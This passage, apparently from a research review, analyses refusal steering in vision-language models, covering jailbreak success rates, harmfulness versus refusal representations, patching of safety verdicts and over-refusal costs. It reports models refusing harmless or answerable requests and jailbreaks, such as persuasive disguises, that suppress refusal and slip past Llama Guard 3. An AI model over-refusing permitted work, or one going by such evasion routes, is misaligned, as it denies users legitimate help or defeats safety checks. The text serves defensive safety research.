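Park and colleagues compared a direction fitted to each query with a global direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless text requests. Across five kinds of attack on the 7B model, they report an average success rate of 8.3% with the fitted direction and 25.9% with the global one. Their detailed results give different averages, 6.5% to 6.7% for the fitted direction and 16.7% to 24.8% for the global one, depending on which harmful requests they used. The undefended model's average was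 48.3%. In both sets of figures, the success rate with the fitted direction was less than half the rate with the global one.

The formula largely explains the fitted vector's advantage. A global vector moves an activation to the refusal average only if the activation starts at the harmless average, and a query with an image may start far from there. The fitted vector moves the activation to the refusal average from any starting point. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the starting point matters, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate refusal direction for each query.

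Much of the safety came from the added text. Answering queries with the description and safety instruction attached, but without steering, gave attack success rates of 7.1%, 2.8% and 3.5% on three of the attack sets, about the same as the full method. But this lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual questions, from 30.5 to 28.6, while the full method kept it at 30.5. Steering mainly helped by letting harmless queries go through without the extra text.

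Other side effects were small for this model. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.0% to 7.2% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 27.7% on OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. With AutoSteer, a competing method, the rates were 62.4% and 89.3%. MM-Vet scores fell by two points for LLaVA-OneVision and 1.8 for Qwen-VL-Chat. All of these models are old by late 2026, and the tests don't seem to include an attacker who had adapted to the method.

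### Recognising harm and refusing

Both methods assume that a refusal direction tracks harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that text-only models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that marks where the answer should start. Activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model refused at the second. A harmful instruction that the model accepted was therefore close to other harmful instructions at the first position and to harmless, accepted ones at the second.

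Zhao and colleagues then took a direction from each position and tested its effect. After each instruction, they added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replies "No" when the instruction is harmless. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

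In this test, the change to "Certainly" is more convincing than the answer "No". "No" is also a natural word for a refusal, so steering towards refusal could produce it without the model judging harm. A general push to refuse can't explain the change to "Certainly", so the test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement.

Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A classifier that used the harmfulness signal detected 75% of requests disguised with persuasive arguments, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. The harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal directions did.

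MARS reads the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that language models encode refusal rather than harm. If multimodal models work the same way, MARS amplifies a weak tendency to refuse. It will then miss requests that the model represents as harmful but has no tendency to refuse. A better design might measure harm at the end of the user's instruction and apply the refusal direction later. Risk-adaptive steering separates measurement from steering, but its risk score measures how close the model is to refusing a reworded query rather than harm itself.

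### Where a seen hazard gets lost

In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (October 2026), Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues traced safety judgements through multimodal models. They built pairs of inputs that are nearly identical but have opposite correct answers. In 57 pairs, one word of the request changes, as in standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. In another 60, a small part of the image changes, such as the colour of a traffic light. Every image and every request is harmless on its own. The models judged whether the combination was safe, and for the image pairs they also answered a question about the changed detail.

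Three models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3 families, judged 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of these cases, the model had correctly answered the yes-or-no question about the detail. In 54 of the 78, it was right about both images in the pair, which makes lucky guessing a less likely explanation. These results agree with the earlier reading of Qwen3-VL's unsafe responses, most of which mentioned the dangerous object without recognising the danger.

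#### Three stages

To find where the judgement forms, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied activations from the safe input into the model's run on the unsafe one, at one layer and a chosen set of positions. If $P_s$ and $P_u$ are the model's probabilities of answering "safe" for the two inputs, and $\tilde{P}_u$ is its probability for the unsafe input after copying, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}_u - P_u}{P_s - P_u}$$

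Recovery is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the "safe" judgement. It was high for the changed word or image region in early layers, and for the text that follows in middle layers. From a certain layer on, copying at the last input token alone gave a recovery of 0.91 to 0.96, whereas in earlier layers it gave almost none. This layer was about the 45th of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, the 19th of 28 in InternVL3 and the 26th of 48 in Gemma 3, and it was nearly the same for text and image pairs.

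At that layer, one direction determines the judgement for both text pairs and image pairs. The average difference between safe and unsafe inputs was similar for the two kinds of pair (cosine similarity 0.92), and a direction from either kind could change judgements on the other. Random directions of the same length recovered at most 5%.

When the team reversed the question, so that "yes" meant unsafe, the original direction still moved the judgement towards "safe" in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 for Gemma 3. The direction therefore isn't just a preference for one answer word. This is stronger evidence for a shared representation across modalities than MARS's refusal rates, because the inputs differ so little that vocabulary, image style and data source can't explain the result.

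#### Why steering the last token isn't enough

When a model detected a hazardous detail in an image but failed to recognise the danger, the information was usually lost between the image and the text after it. The text's activations moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as they did in pairs that the model judged correctly. When the model had to answer a question about the detail instead, the same measure was 75% to 85%.

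The team's repair strengthens this text's attention to the 10% of image parts that would push it furthest towards "unsafe". It recovered 32 of 59 hazards that the models had detected but misjudged. None of the four alternatives, which included steering and a different decision threshold, recovered more than 18. The number of image pairs with both judgements correct rose from 66 to 93 out of 180, so the repair didn't just make the models call everything unsafe. It also improved results on a separate benchmark without any adjustment.

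These results fit Park and colleagues' explanation that the model attends only weakly to the dangerous region. Describing the image in words and boosting attention directly both help information from the picture reach the text. Steering at the end can change how the model responds to that information, but it can't supply details that didn't reach the text.

The study traces yes-or-no judgements about safety, so it separates seeing a hazard from judging it, but does not separate judging it from refusing. In one further test, steering towards "unsafe" raised the share of free-form answers in which the models warned about risks from 42–53% to 60–82%. A model could still judge a request unsafe and answer it anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found in text-only models.

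### Refusing with the answer in view

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing a question it can answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave three models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to decline whenever the answer was uncertain or not visible. The instruction made all three decline more often. For Qwen3-VL, the refusal rate rose from zero to 0.32 on one set of questions and 0.56 on another. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they look like fractions (32% and 56%).

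To check whether the models had stopped using the picture, Gupta and Chakraborty replaced it with a corrupted version and measured how much the score of the answer's first token changed. The picture still affected this score when the model declined to answer. They conclude that the model can get the answer from the picture but doesn't give it. The measurement only partly supports this, because the first token of a refusal can depend on the picture even if the model can't work out the answer. But the models had answered the same questions without the cautious instruction, so the picture itself had not become harder to read.

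#### Random and shuffled controls

If steering increases refusals, the cause may be the chosen direction or the disturbance from steering in any direction. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested this on harmless questions that can't be answered from the image. For each model, they computed a direction from questions it naturally refused or answered. They compared this direction with two others of equal strength, a random one and one computed from the same data after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels within each type of question.

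In all three models, the real direction led to 4.9 to 11.9 percentage points more refusals than either control. The shuffled control rules out the data's general subject matter as the cause of the extra refusals. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, and MMMU accuracy changed by less than half a point. However, the team used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, and tested these controls with only two of the seven prompt formats.

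These results concern missing information, so they don't show that a direction for refusing harmful requests would be equally selective. MARS would benefit from the same controls. Its published tests remove one component at a time, but they don't replace the refusal direction with a random or shuffled one.

Suresh and colleagues also found that steering was much weaker than training. Two training methods raised refusal rates from 14–35% to 84–95%. But up to a third of the trained models' responses contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer, which is another reason not to rely on refusal phrases to measure safety.

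### The cost in harmless requests

Most requests are harmless, so even a small increase in the over-refusal rate means many more harmless requests are refused, as with a monitor's false alarms. The next table applies MARS's results on ViSU to 100,000 image descriptions, 100 of which involve a harmful image, and counts only the refusals that MARS adds.

| Model | Extra harmful images refused | Extra harmless images refused |
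|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Molmo2 | 68 | 7,200 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 59 | 9,800 |
| Qwen3-VL | 64 | 2,100 |
| Qwen3.5 | 28 | 500 |

For InternVL 3.5, MARS would refuse about 165 more harmless images for each additional harmful one. An operator might accept that ratio for a service that attracts many harmful requests, but probably not for a general assistant. Qwen3.5 has the best ratio, about 18 to one, but it lost a quarter of its MMMU accuracy.

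A separate detector that decides when to steer could help, as it did in the text-only work described earlier. MARS's one-sided rule already works as a detector, but it uses the same direction for detection and steering, and its threshold depends on coloured images. An operator could instead calibrate the threshold on recent harmless traffic, as for a monitor, and should include alarming-looking but harmless pictures, such as those of surgery or a kitchen knife. ViSU's safe images are ordinary photographs from COCO, so the number of unnecessary refusals in practice could be higher than in the table.
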